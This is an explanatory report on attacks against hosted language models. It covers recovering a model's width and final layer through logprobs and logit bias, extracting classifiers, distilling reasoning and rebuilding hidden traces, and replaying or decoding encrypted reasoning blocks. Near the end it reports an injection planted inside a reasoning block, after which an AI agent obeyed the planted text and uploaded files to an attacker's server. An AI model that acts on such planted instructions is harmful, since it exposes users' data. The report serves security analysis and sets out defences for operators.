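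In practice, rounding errors mean that no column is an exact mixture of the others, so the attacker uses a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard calculation that splits a matrix into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. For the toy matrix, the strengths, called singular values, are 12.5, 5.7 and 0. Rounding would turn the zero into a very small number, so the attacker looks for the largest relative drop from one value to the next. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and found the width of five to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions but gave 757, because it uses only 757 at the precision at which they ran it.

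The same data also give the attacker the layer itself, but only in the form W × G, where G is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. In the example, the first two columns of logits are already a version of this kind, in which token D has the row (0, 3) instead of (2, −1). Each of the attacker's rows is the true row multiplied by the same 2 × 2 matrix, whose columns are the hidden vectors for prompts 1 and 2. The SVD recovers a version of W more accurately because it uses all the prompts.

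Further requests can't fully determine G, because the layers below could mix their hidden numbers differently and W could undo the mixing, leaving every answer the same. Carlini and colleagues found a way to narrow G down to a rotation or reflection, which removes about half of the unknowns, but the method's computing time can grow as the sixth power of *h*, and they demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

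### Getting the logits from logprobs and logit bias

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. Some did return the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and accept a logit bias, and that was enough. As in the earlier example with "green", a bias can push an unlikely token into view. The attacker adds the same large bias, B, to four tokens at once, so that they join the usual favourite, R, among the five reported. If *y* stands for a returned logprob and *z* for an original logit, then for each of the four tokens

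z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

The subtraction works because softmax lowers all five scores by the same unknown amount. The attacker then repeats this for the next four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt. This gives each logit only relative to R, but subtracting one token's logits from all the others does not raise the rank above *h*. To save requests, the team also used the bias to make the model repeat one token. Each repetition lengthens the text, so every position in the answer serves as a new prompt.

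OpenAI gave permission for a test on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

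The team therefore extracted the final layers of ada and babbage for under $20 in total. With the best choice of G, the average error in the weights was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. For the other three models, they measured only the width, to protect the weights. The paper's $2,000 figure for GPT-3.5-turbo is for the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much.

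Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from GPT-3.5-turbo in February 2024 and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th, but they estimated the width at 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. This is a guess, and the power-of-two rule is not very reliable, since OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. Carlini's team measured the widths of two other versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI asked them not to publish the results.

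### What the providers changed

According to the Carlini team's web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that use logprobs and logit bias together. OpenAI's API stopped applying the bias to the logprobs it returns. Anthropic's models weren't vulnerable because the company had never offered logit bias.

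The changes made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. If an endpoint accepts a bias and always returns the most likely token, an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token appears. The bias required equals the gap between that token's logit and the highest logit. A binary search finds this gap in about ten requests. Biasing many tokens at once is more efficient, because each response then shows that the returned token's biased logit is higher than all the others. Carlini and colleagues measured the number of requests needed per logit. The last column below applies their rates to a model with 100,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden dimensions, at the $5 per million requests that Finlayson and colleagues' estimates imply.

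| What the endpoint allows | Requests per logit | Bits of precision | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, with five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 | $512 |
| Bias, with one logprob | 1.0 | 6.1 | $2,048 |
| Bias only, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 | $20,480 |
| Bias only, many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 | $7,578 |

Separating the two settings therefore made the attack about 15 times more expensive. Carlini and colleagues calculate that no attack limited to bias and text could save much more than one of the 3.7 requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimate a cost of $16,384 without logprobs, but they appear to have allowed only eight steps per token to narrow a gap from 100 to one millionth. Repeated halving takes 27 steps, which would cost about $55,000. The difference doesn't matter in practice because the table includes a cheaper method.

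Allowing only one logprob and a bias of −1 or 0 is also a weak defence. In the earlier "blue, grey, green" example, lowering the score of "green" by 1 raises the probability of "blue" from 0.665 to 0.705. The attacker can calculate from that rise that "green" had a probability of 0.090. The method needs only one request per logit, but its precision is low, so the attacker may have to repeat requests.

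Finlayson and colleagues also point out that someone who already has the final layer needs only 4,096 logits for a new prompt and can calculate the other 96,000 or so, as the attacker did with tokens C, D and E. This makes full outputs about 24 times cheaper to collect. One person could also publish the recovered layer for everyone else to use. But the shortcut doesn't make the layer cheaper to recover, and it stops working when the provider retrains that layer.

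Removing logit bias altogether would work, since Finlayson and colleagues know of no way to recover full outputs without it. But providers have a reason to keep it, because customers use it to block words or steer the text. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a learned set of biases to adapt a model whose weights the customer can't change. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's API as offering logit bias, greedy decoding and the top token's logprob, so the slower attack seems to have remained possible on some models more than a year after the fix.

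### Later attacks on the same settings

The most direct follow-up, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026), concerns the added constant that logprobs hide. No request could reveal this constant in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The attack relies on the gap between neighbouring numbers in a common 32-bit format, which doubles at each power of two. The gap is about 0.000002 just below 32 and about 0.000004 just above 32.

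Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. The attacker adds 2 to the first and slightly more than 4 to the second. The second total should be larger, but the difference is too small to register above 32, so the computer rounds it away and records a tie. If the logits were 29.875 and 27.875, the totals would fall below 32, where the numbers are closer together, and the second token would win. The endpoint can therefore return different tokens in the two cases, even though the probabilities before the bias are identical.

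Chen and Gong recover both original logits in at most 52 requests. The method worked on all 128 test inputs with a small Qwen model in each of three widely used serving programs. They also extracted the whole final layer of a tiny model, with 512 tokens and 64 hidden dimensions, from token choices alone. The proof assumes 32-bit addition, greedy decoding and logits that stay the same from one request to the next, and the attacker must know roughly what range the logits fall in. The attacker still doesn't know the matrix G, so the practical benefit is small. A provider can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias.

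Even without logit bias, logprobs can reveal the numerical precision of a model's logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues look for a constant that turns the returned logprobs back into numbers that a given format can represent. One API call was enough to show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

None of this work recovers a second layer. The rank argument depends on a single matrix multiplication, and the layers beneath the final one include steps that are not simple multiplications. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theft of whole language models, but it starts from the hidden Markov model, a much older and simpler kind.

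### When the base model is public

Many companies build a classifier by taking a public language model and adding a small private layer, trained for instance to sort reviews into positive and negative. An attacker who knows which public model a company used can run it themselves and calculate the hidden vector for any sentence. The private weights are then the only unknowns, with no G to account for. Finding them is the logistic regression problem from the start of this section, with a few hundred inputs instead of two. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) call this grey-box extraction in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*.

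The attack was tested on classifiers built on BERT, a public model from Google whose hidden vectors have 768 numbers. When the provider had left BERT unchanged, at most 1,536 requests were enough to make a copy that agreed with the target on every test input. The requests can be ordinary sentences like those real customers send, so the provider has little chance of noticing them.

The attack is much weaker if the company also trained the public part, because the attacker's hidden vectors are then only approximately right. On the review task, the attack's agreement with the target was 10% below that of the best attack that trains a copy on the target's answers, but it used 1,821 requests instead of 67,349. It did poorly on a harder task, judging how two sentences relate. A hybrid attack first trains a copy on the target's answers, then uses the copy's hidden vectors to solve for the last layer.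 This improved accuracy by up to 3% and agreement by up to 4%, with no extra requests.

This may be a more serious threat for a small firm than the attack on OpenAI's models. The private layer is the only part the firm made itself, and an attacker who takes it has a complete, working product.

### What one layer is worth to a rival

The final layer of a large language model is worth very little to a competing developer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden dimensions, it contains about 410 million weights, or 6% of a 7-billion-weight model. The attacker knows these weights only up to the matrix G, which has 17 million unknown entries. The layer is useless without the layers below it, because it converts their hidden vectors into tokens, and a competitor already has a final layer that fits its own model. Finlayson and colleagues likewise conclude that knowing the width would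 not help a competitor improve its model, and Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer.

A rival can use the width to make a rough estimate of the model's size, and so of what it costs to run. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have many more. A rival would probably pay a few hundred dollars to know the width, but not thousands for the rest of the layer. Buying the target's text answers and training on them would be a better use of the money.

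Customers and auditors may have more use for the method than thieves do. The set of outputs a model can produce identifies it. Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one saved version of a small open model did not fit the versions saved just before and after it. With enough logprobs, a customer could detect that a provider had quietly changed its model, and the developer of an open model could catch a company selling that model in breach of the licence.

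The layer would be more useful to an attacker if it helped them recover more of the model. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so there might be only one choice of G that turns the recovered matrix into numbers that fit the format. Finding that G is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier. Carlini and colleagues suggest this approach but do not try it.

### Checking an endpoint

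An operator should first list every way to reach the model, including old versions and other companies' clouds, and note which return logprobs or accept a logit bias. For those that do both, the operator can send the same prompt with and without a bias on one token and compare the returned logprobs. If the bias changes them, the cheapest attack in the table works. The operator should also check whether the API returns logprobs for the prompt's own tokens. OpenAI once allowed this, which let an attacker collect many sets of logprobs from one request.

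If the endpoint accepts a bias but the logprobs don't respond to it, the attack's feasibility depends on how many requests the attacker can send. Finding the width, *h*, requires logits for only slightly more than *h* tokens on each of slightly more than *h* prompts. For a width of 4,096 and 3.7 requests per logit, that is about 62 million requests, or 72 days for one account sending ten a second. Recovering the whole layer would take 1.5 billion requests, or nearly five years at the same rate. An attacker with 100 accounts could recover the layer in under three weeks, so a limit on each account is not enough by itself.

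The operator can also test the attack easily, because it already has the weights. It can round the true logits or add noise to them, as the API would, and see whether the singular values still drop at *h*. Storing the weights at lower precision is unlikely to prevent the attack. Carlini and colleagues found the width of a Llama model just as easily when they stored it in 4 or 8 bits as in 16. If the attack succeeds in the test and customers use logit bias only to forbid words, the operator can replace logit bias with a list of blocked tokens, which prevents the attack.

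An attacker can recover a classifier's private layer with about twice as many requests as its base model has hidden dimensions, if the classifier returns probabilities and the base model is public and has not been trained further. The operator needs to check whether these three conditions hold.

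## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its outputs

Distillation, which means training another model on the target's answers, is more useful to a rival developer than parameter recovery. Companies often distil their own models to pass skills from an expensive teacher model to a cheaper student. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which the teacher's owner has not agreed to. The training works the same way in both cases.

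### From prompts to a trained student

The attacker first gathers prompts that cover the skill they want to copy, many of which are available in public collections. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) used 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts-114k, a free set covering mathematics, science, programming and logic. A program then sends the prompts to the endpoint and saves the replies. Collecting 10,000 replies from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28, or about 1.7 cents each. That price includes reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills for but hides from the customer.

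The attacker next throws out bad examples. If a question has a known answer, a program can discard every reply that gets it wrong. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tests several more selective methods. In one, the teacher answers each question in several styles of reasoning, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on a measure computed with the student, such as the probability the student already assigns to the text. In another, the teacher rewrites the student's draft. A third, STaR, keeps the student's own reasoning for questions the student already answers correctly. An attacker could use that idea to save money by buying teacher replies only for questions the student gets wrong.

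Editing can also turn a small set of outputs into a larger training set. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, which relays a Reuters investigation of November 2026, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had the cheaper GPT-4o mini translate and process them, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters.

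Next, the attacker fine-tunes the student. Zhang's team made three passes over their examples on eight GPUs. The attacker then tests the student on questions outside the training set and compares it with the same model before fine-tuning, a comparison that many claims about distillation leave out.

### What the student learns from each token

With text alone, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

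Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. The loss is small when the student is likely to write the same answer.

If the attacker has the teacher's full probabilities, q, the loss at each position becomes

L = −Σ q(i) log p(i)

where the sum runs over every token i in the vocabulary. In both cases, training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The table applies this to the earlier example, "The sky is", with an invented student. The text-only column assumes that the teacher happened to write "blue", which makes the target 1 for "blue" and 0 for the other tokens.

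| Next token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the word "blue" | Push from full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.665 | 0.500 | +0.500 | +0.165 |
| grey | 0.245 | 0.200 | −0.200 | +0.045 |
| green | 0.090 | 0.300 | −0.300 | −0.210 |

Training on the single word pushes "grey" down, although the student's probability for it is already too low. The average push over many samples from the teacher equals the last column, so more samples would correct this, but the attacker has to buy them. Estimating the 0.090 for "green" with a typical error of one percentage point would take about 800 samples at the same point in the text. The full probabilities give exact values at every position in the answer.

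Few attackers of a hosted model will get this benefit, because none of the commercial endpoints described earlier returns all the probabilities. A student model also can't use the teacher's probabilities directly if the two models split text into tokens differently.

In a related method, the student writes the text and the teacher scores every token. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, recommends this because the student gets detailed feedback on its own mistakes, and argues that this makes much better use of computing power. The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(i) log(p(i) / q(i)), which penalises the student most for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability, such as "green" in the example above. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for the tokens the student generates, so it suits developers who hold both models. An outsider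 could approximate it only through an endpoint that returns logprobs for the prompt's own tokens.

### The teacher as judge and as agent

An attacker without those logprobs can use the teacher as a grader instead. The student writes several answers to a question, the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. According to Just Security, DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude in this way. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, also lists a teacher's judgments about which answers are better, and why, among the things another model can learn from.

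Having the teacher judge the student's answers can cost less than buying answers from the teacher. At the token prices assumed earlier, an exchange with a 3,000-token answer costs 6.4 cents, while having the teacher read 3,200 tokens and reply with a 50-token verdict costs 1.4 cents, provided it doesn't reason at length first. But the student's answers change as it trains, so the attacker needs new verdicts, whereas the teacher's saved answers remain useful. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* cites a former Alibaba engineer who told Reuters that a team pays once for the solution to a hard problem and can then train on it repeatedly.

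Training on transcripts of tool use teaches the student when to search, which file to open and how to recover from an error, which a finished answer need not show. When a model works as an agent, it writes a command, a program runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. If the tools run on the customer's computer, the customer already has the commands and results. The attacker can also filter these transcripts without human graders, for instance by keeping only the programming sessions where the final code passes its tests. According to Just Security, two of the three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026 concentrated on tool use.

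### What the student gains

Early experiments had mixed results. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied language classifiers and question-answering models, each built for one narrow task, for a few hundred dollars. The copies performed only slightly worse than the originals, even when the prompts were random sequences of words. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to copy ChatGPT, a general assistant. Human raters liked the copies, which had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. In more targeted tests, the copies showed little or no improvement on tasks that the training examples did not cover well.

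The later results on reasoning are better, mainly because the student model is trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained two small open models on 10,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning traces anyone can read. The numbers are percentages of correct answers on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

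| Student and training data | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| Trained on R1's answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Trained on R1's traces and answers | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| Trained on R1's answers | 44.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Trained on R1's traces and answers | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |

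Training on answers alone made Qwen worse on all three tests. Training with the traces raised its score by 15 points on JEEBench but barely changed it on MATH500, and Zhang's team think Qwen's makers had already tuned it for that test. Llama gained 17 points on MATH500 but got worse at programming. R1 scores 91.6%, 87.1% and 74.9% on the three tests, so both models still score far below it.

Ten thousand examples is a small training set by current standards. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) mentions OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a student of about the same size whose developers trained it on 30 million examples from a later version of R1. The results above therefore show what a cheap attempt achieves, and a well-funded laboratory could achieve much more.

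### Exact reasoning or visible outputs

Most leading hosted models hide their reasoning traces, and OpenAI has studied how much this affects copying. It started every run from the same pretrained student model and trained it on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one version of the student on the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that a customer normally sees, and the other on the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

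After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the exact-trace student then did better only at the largest computing budget tested, while the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes these as inference budgets, meaning the computing a student may use to answer a question.

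One possible explanation is that a student trained on long traces also learns to reason at length, and reaches its token limit before answering when that limit is small. A student trained on summaries might reach an answer sooner. If so, the reversal matters less to an attacker seeking help with difficult cyberattacks, who could let the model run for a long time, than to a company selling a cheap assistant, which pays for every extra token.

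OpenAI concludes that protecting the traces can still limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills. The advantage at the largest budget supports this, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep them hidden. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues are more sceptical in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They find that once attackers add reinforcement learning, data easily obtained from current APIs improves reasoning as much as full hidden traces do. They also object to the common practice of testing a defence immediately after distillation, because a real attacker would keep training.

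Both studies suggest that further training makes up for much of what the provider hides, so an owner who measures the value of hidden traces right after fine-tuning will probably overestimate it.

### Rebuilding the missing traces

An attacker can also have another model write the missing reasoning. Zhang and colleagues call this trace inversion, and it takes three steps.

The attacker first collects questions, traces and answers from an open reasoning model, and writes a summary of each trace in the style of the target's summaries. They then train an inversion model to produce the trace when given the question, answer and summary. The loss is the same as before, with the trace as the text to predict:

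L = −log p(trace | question, answer, summary)

Next, the attacker sends questions to the hosted target and passes the target's answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a plausible trace for each question. Finally, the attacker trains the student on the questions, the invented traces and the target's real answers. If the target gives no summaries, the attacker trains the inversion model without them.

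When R1 was the target, its real traces were available for comparison and averaged 6,131 tokens. An untrained model asked to fill in the reasoning produced about 1,000 tokens. An inversion model trained on a weak 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner produced 4,972, and its overlap with the real words scored 53 out of 100. The reconstructed traces therefore match only some of the original wording, but for training they only need to lead sensibly from the question to a correct answer.

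The best-known result uses GPT-5.4 mini as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the student. Training on reconstructed traces raised the student's MATH500 score to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% for training on answers alone. This gain looks smaller alongside the experiment's other results.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
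| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| R1's own traces, without GPT-5.4 mini | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Traces rebuilt by a model trained on R1 | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| The weak reasoner's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Traces rebuilt by a model trained on the weak reasoner | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 |

The student scored 71.2% before training, so training on the reconstructed traces added 4.8 points. An attacker could also have trained on R1's free traces without contacting OpenAI. The reconstructed traces beat that option by 3.8 points on MATH500, but that is only 19 questions out of 500 and could be due to chance. There was no difference on JEEBench, and the free traces did better on programming. Llama did worse with the reconstructed traces than with R1's own on two of the three tests.

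These results are unsurprising because R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. The weak reasoner is a better stand-in for an attacker whose target is far ahead of every open model. With the weak reasoner, a student trained on the reconstructed traces scored 10 points higher on MATH500 and 12 points higher on JEEBench than one trained on the weak reasoner's own traces. But it scored only 2 and 3 points higher than the untrained student on those benchmarks, and it scored lower on programming.

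More requests may help. In a separate comparison, the student scored 67.0% on MATH500 with 5,000 requests, 77.6% with 10,000 and 80.8% with 15,000. So the method seems to work and costs a few hundred dollars in requests, but the jump from 68.4% to 76.0% exaggerates the hosted model's contribution. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers have sometimes been able to steal the exact traces, in which case they don't need to reconstruct them.

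### What does not carry over

A student model learns mostly from the situations in its training examples. If none of the prompts sent to the teacher concern medieval law, the student will learn little about it from the teacher's outputs. A model with 7 billion parameters also can't hold all the knowledge in a much larger one. The attacker still needs a capable base model and the computing power to train and run it.

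The form of the training examples can also harm the student model. Training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers cut the student's programming score from 28.9% to 0.8%. In another test, Zhang's team trained Llama on reconstructed traces for most questions but on bare answers for programming. Its score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, rose from 20.7% to 51.2%, but its score on the longer LiveCodeBench problems fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. An attacker may therefore need several rounds of training to find a good mixture of examples, and would have to pay for them on top of the API requests.

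A student model often lacks its teacher's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that check prompts and answers on the provider's servers, and training on the teacher's outputs doesn't copy them. An attacker can also keep the teacher's refusals out of the training set, either by removing them or by asking only questions the teacher will answer. OpenAI is concerned that even harmless examples may teach dangerous skills. A student that learns to find software flaws from thousands of defensive exercises may be able to use the same skill to attack, without having been trained on the teacher's refusals to do so.

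Unwanted traits can get lost in the same way. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open models on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. They rated the teacher 45 points more censored on questions sensitive to China than on matched questions about other subjects. The students became better at finance but no more censored. The researchers work for a company that sells such models, and they tested one subject, so the result does not prove that a teacher's biases never transfer. It fits the view that the choice of prompts largely decides what a student picks up.

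### How much progress comes from copying?

American officials and several security specialists think distillation explains a good deal of China's AI progress. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls theft through distillation part of the reason. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the practice as a national security threat and as part of a wider Chinese effort to overcome limits on computing power. The argument has some merit, because a laboratory that starts with a ready-made solution to a difficult problem avoids the many failed attempts it would take to find one.

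People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs also account for the progress. Chinese officials told their American counterparts at a meeting in July 2026 that distillation was an ordinary technique and that they were willing to act on proven theft. Moonshot AI denied that month that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

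The two positions are compatible, since a laboratory can design a good model and also train it on somebody else's answers. The disagreement is about how much each contributed, and the request counts that providers publish do little to settle it. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude, which would contain 48 billion output tokens if each had 3,000. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 300 times as many. The copied text could not have replaced the general training that gives a model its knowledge of language and the world. But it could have mattered a great deal in the final stages of training, which use a much smaller amount of carefully chosen text to teach a model to reason or use tools.

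Just Security reports that a senior American official believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If so, some of the efficiency that people attribute to copying may come from computing power that outsiders didn't count.

Distillation probably saves these laboratories months of work on particular skills, but there is no good public evidence that it accounts for most of their progress. Testing this would require training the same base model twice, once with the copied answers and once with the best available substitute. Only the laboratories could do this at full scale.

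### Judging whether a model is a copy

An accusation of copying can mean that a firm collected a model's answers, that it trained on them, or that much of its product's ability came from them. Account records may prove that the firm collected the answers. To show that the product is a copy in substance, an accuser must show that its ability came from those answers, which requires comparing it with what the firm could have built without them.

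Yu and colleagues ran such a comparison, training one model on DeepSeek's outputs and another on its own outputs. Both reached the same score in financial reasoning. The first model was DeepSeek's student in the ordinary sense, but it could have reached that score by training on its own outputs. Someone who saw only its scores before and after training would have given DeepSeek the credit.

Similar style is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. A model may use another's characteristic phrases, or even give the other's name as its own, because the public web now contains a lot of AI-written text. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Suppose two models each get 80% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions right, with four options per question. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 40 questions and would choose the same wrong option on about 13, so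 100 identical wrong answers would be too many to attribute to chance. But some questions mislead most models, so the investigator should also count how many wrong answers the suspect model shares with models from unrelated companies.

A strong match on one subject is weak evidence about the rest of the model. A firm may have copied how a rival's model writes software and developed its own model's other skills independently. The investigator should therefore test each skill separately, including skills that the copied answers would not have covered. Distillation is a likely cause if the suspect resembles the target only where the firm collected answers, but a shared source of training data becomes more plausible if the resemblance is equally strong across all skills.

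The owner of a hosted model can test how useful its outputs would be to a copier by training two versions of a good open model, one on the endpoint's visible outputs and the other on traces from the best open reasoning model. The owner then gives both the same further reinforcement learning. The difference in their performance is a fair estimate of what a copier would gain by attacking the endpoint instead of using free data.

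## Extracting hidden reasoning

Providers hide reasoning traces partly because rivals can train on them. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in 2024, it also cited user experience and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, according to PC Gamer's *'Please halt this activity'*. Monitoring, which means reading traces for signs of misbehavior, works best when the traces are candid, so developers are wary of training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable. An unfiltered trace may contain dangerous details or private information that the model leaves out of its answer.

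### Why customers hold traces they cannot read

A model partway through a task needs its earlier reasoning. Suppose a programming agent narrows a fault down to three files and has the customer's computer open the first. When the contents arrive in a new request, the agent still needs its list of the other two. But many APIs are stateless, which means that the server keeps nothing between requests and the customer's program resends the whole conversation each time. Storing the reasoning would cost the provider money, and some customers require the provider to retain none of their data.

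Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypt the trace and send it to the customer with the answer. The customer's program returns the encrypted trace with the next request, and the server decrypts it for the model to read.

The providers appear to use authenticated encryption, so nobody without the key can read the block or change it without the server detecting the change. The server detects changes with a tag, a short code that depends on the key and the block's contents. The tag can also cover data outside the encrypted text, such as the customer's account number, and the server then rejects the block if that data doesn't match.

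If the provider leaves such facts out, the tag proves only that the provider made the block at some point, so an exact copy will pass the check in any conversation and from any account. Encryption also doesn't hide the length of the trace. Once the server has decrypted the block, secrecy depends on whether someone can get the model to repeat the trace.

### Green's warning in May 2026

The cryptographer Matthew Green tested these limits and published the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). He couldn't read or alter the blocks, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers accepted old ones in new conversations and from different accounts. He inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers.

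The model usually gave no sign of having read a replayed block. In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account, and the number appeared in the answer when Green sent the block from another account. When he had told the model to keep something secret, it mostly did so even after a replay. Green showed that the blocks could be reused across accounts, but he had no reliable way to read them.

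Green also found that the length of the reasoning can reveal a secret. He gave a model confidential data with strict instructions not to disclose it, then got the model to reason longer when a chosen bit of the data was 1 than when it was 0. He tested this on a single byte, with ten trials per bit. Response times gave a similar signal, so hiding the block from the user would not prevent the leak.

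Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across conversations and accounts, though he couldn't say exactly what harm would follow otherwise.

### Using a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning

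Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated the harm in tests in early July. Providers train their best models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, and may also filter their output, but cheaper models are often less protected. Because models from the same provider could read one another's reasoning blocks, an attacker could take a block from one of the best models and get a cheaper one to write out the text, without ever sending the better model a suspicious request.

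Every Gemini model in the researchers' compatibility test could read the others' blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read each other's blocks and those of earlier models. The Claude models could also read each other's, except for blocks from Fable 5, which only Fable 5 could read. Providers had a reason to allow this, because customers may want to switch to a cheaper model during a conversation without losing the earlier reasoning. But the Fable 5 exception shows that separating the models was already possible.

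How hard it was to extract the reasoning depended on the weakest model that could read the blocks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the team used one fixed prompt for the whole accuracy test described below. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was more capable and took more work, and the team had to use different prompts for different blocks and make repeated attempts.

The researchers consider two types of attacker. The first, a first-party attacker, decodes hidden reasoning blocks from their own requests. This suits a rival developer who wants training data, but it can also bypass a filter on answers. In the researchers' only example, Claude Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with harmless advice for manufacturers, while its hidden reasoning listed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. That information is fairly mild, but the example shows why checking only the answer may not be enough.

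A third-party attacker uses blocks from other people's sessions. Programmers and researchers often publish logs of their agents' work with the encrypted blocks still in them, and an attacker could decode these to look for passwords. An attacker could also publish a log with a malicious instruction in one of its blocks and wait for someone to download and continue the session. When the researchers tried this on a long research task, Claude Opus 4.7 treated the planted reasoning as its own and uploaded a file to the attacker's server after every change. Checking the visible text beforehand would not have revealed the attack.

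### How accurate the copies were

The researchers did not have the original traces, so they compared lengths. They had each model solve 120 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces and recorded how many reasoning tokens the API reported. They then extracted the traces and counted the tokens in the copies. For most problems the two counts were close.

A matching token count rules out a short summary, but the copy may still contain wrong words. If the decoding model replaced one token in every hundred, the count would stay the same. The check also assumes that the API's counts are accurate, which is reasonable because providers bill by them.

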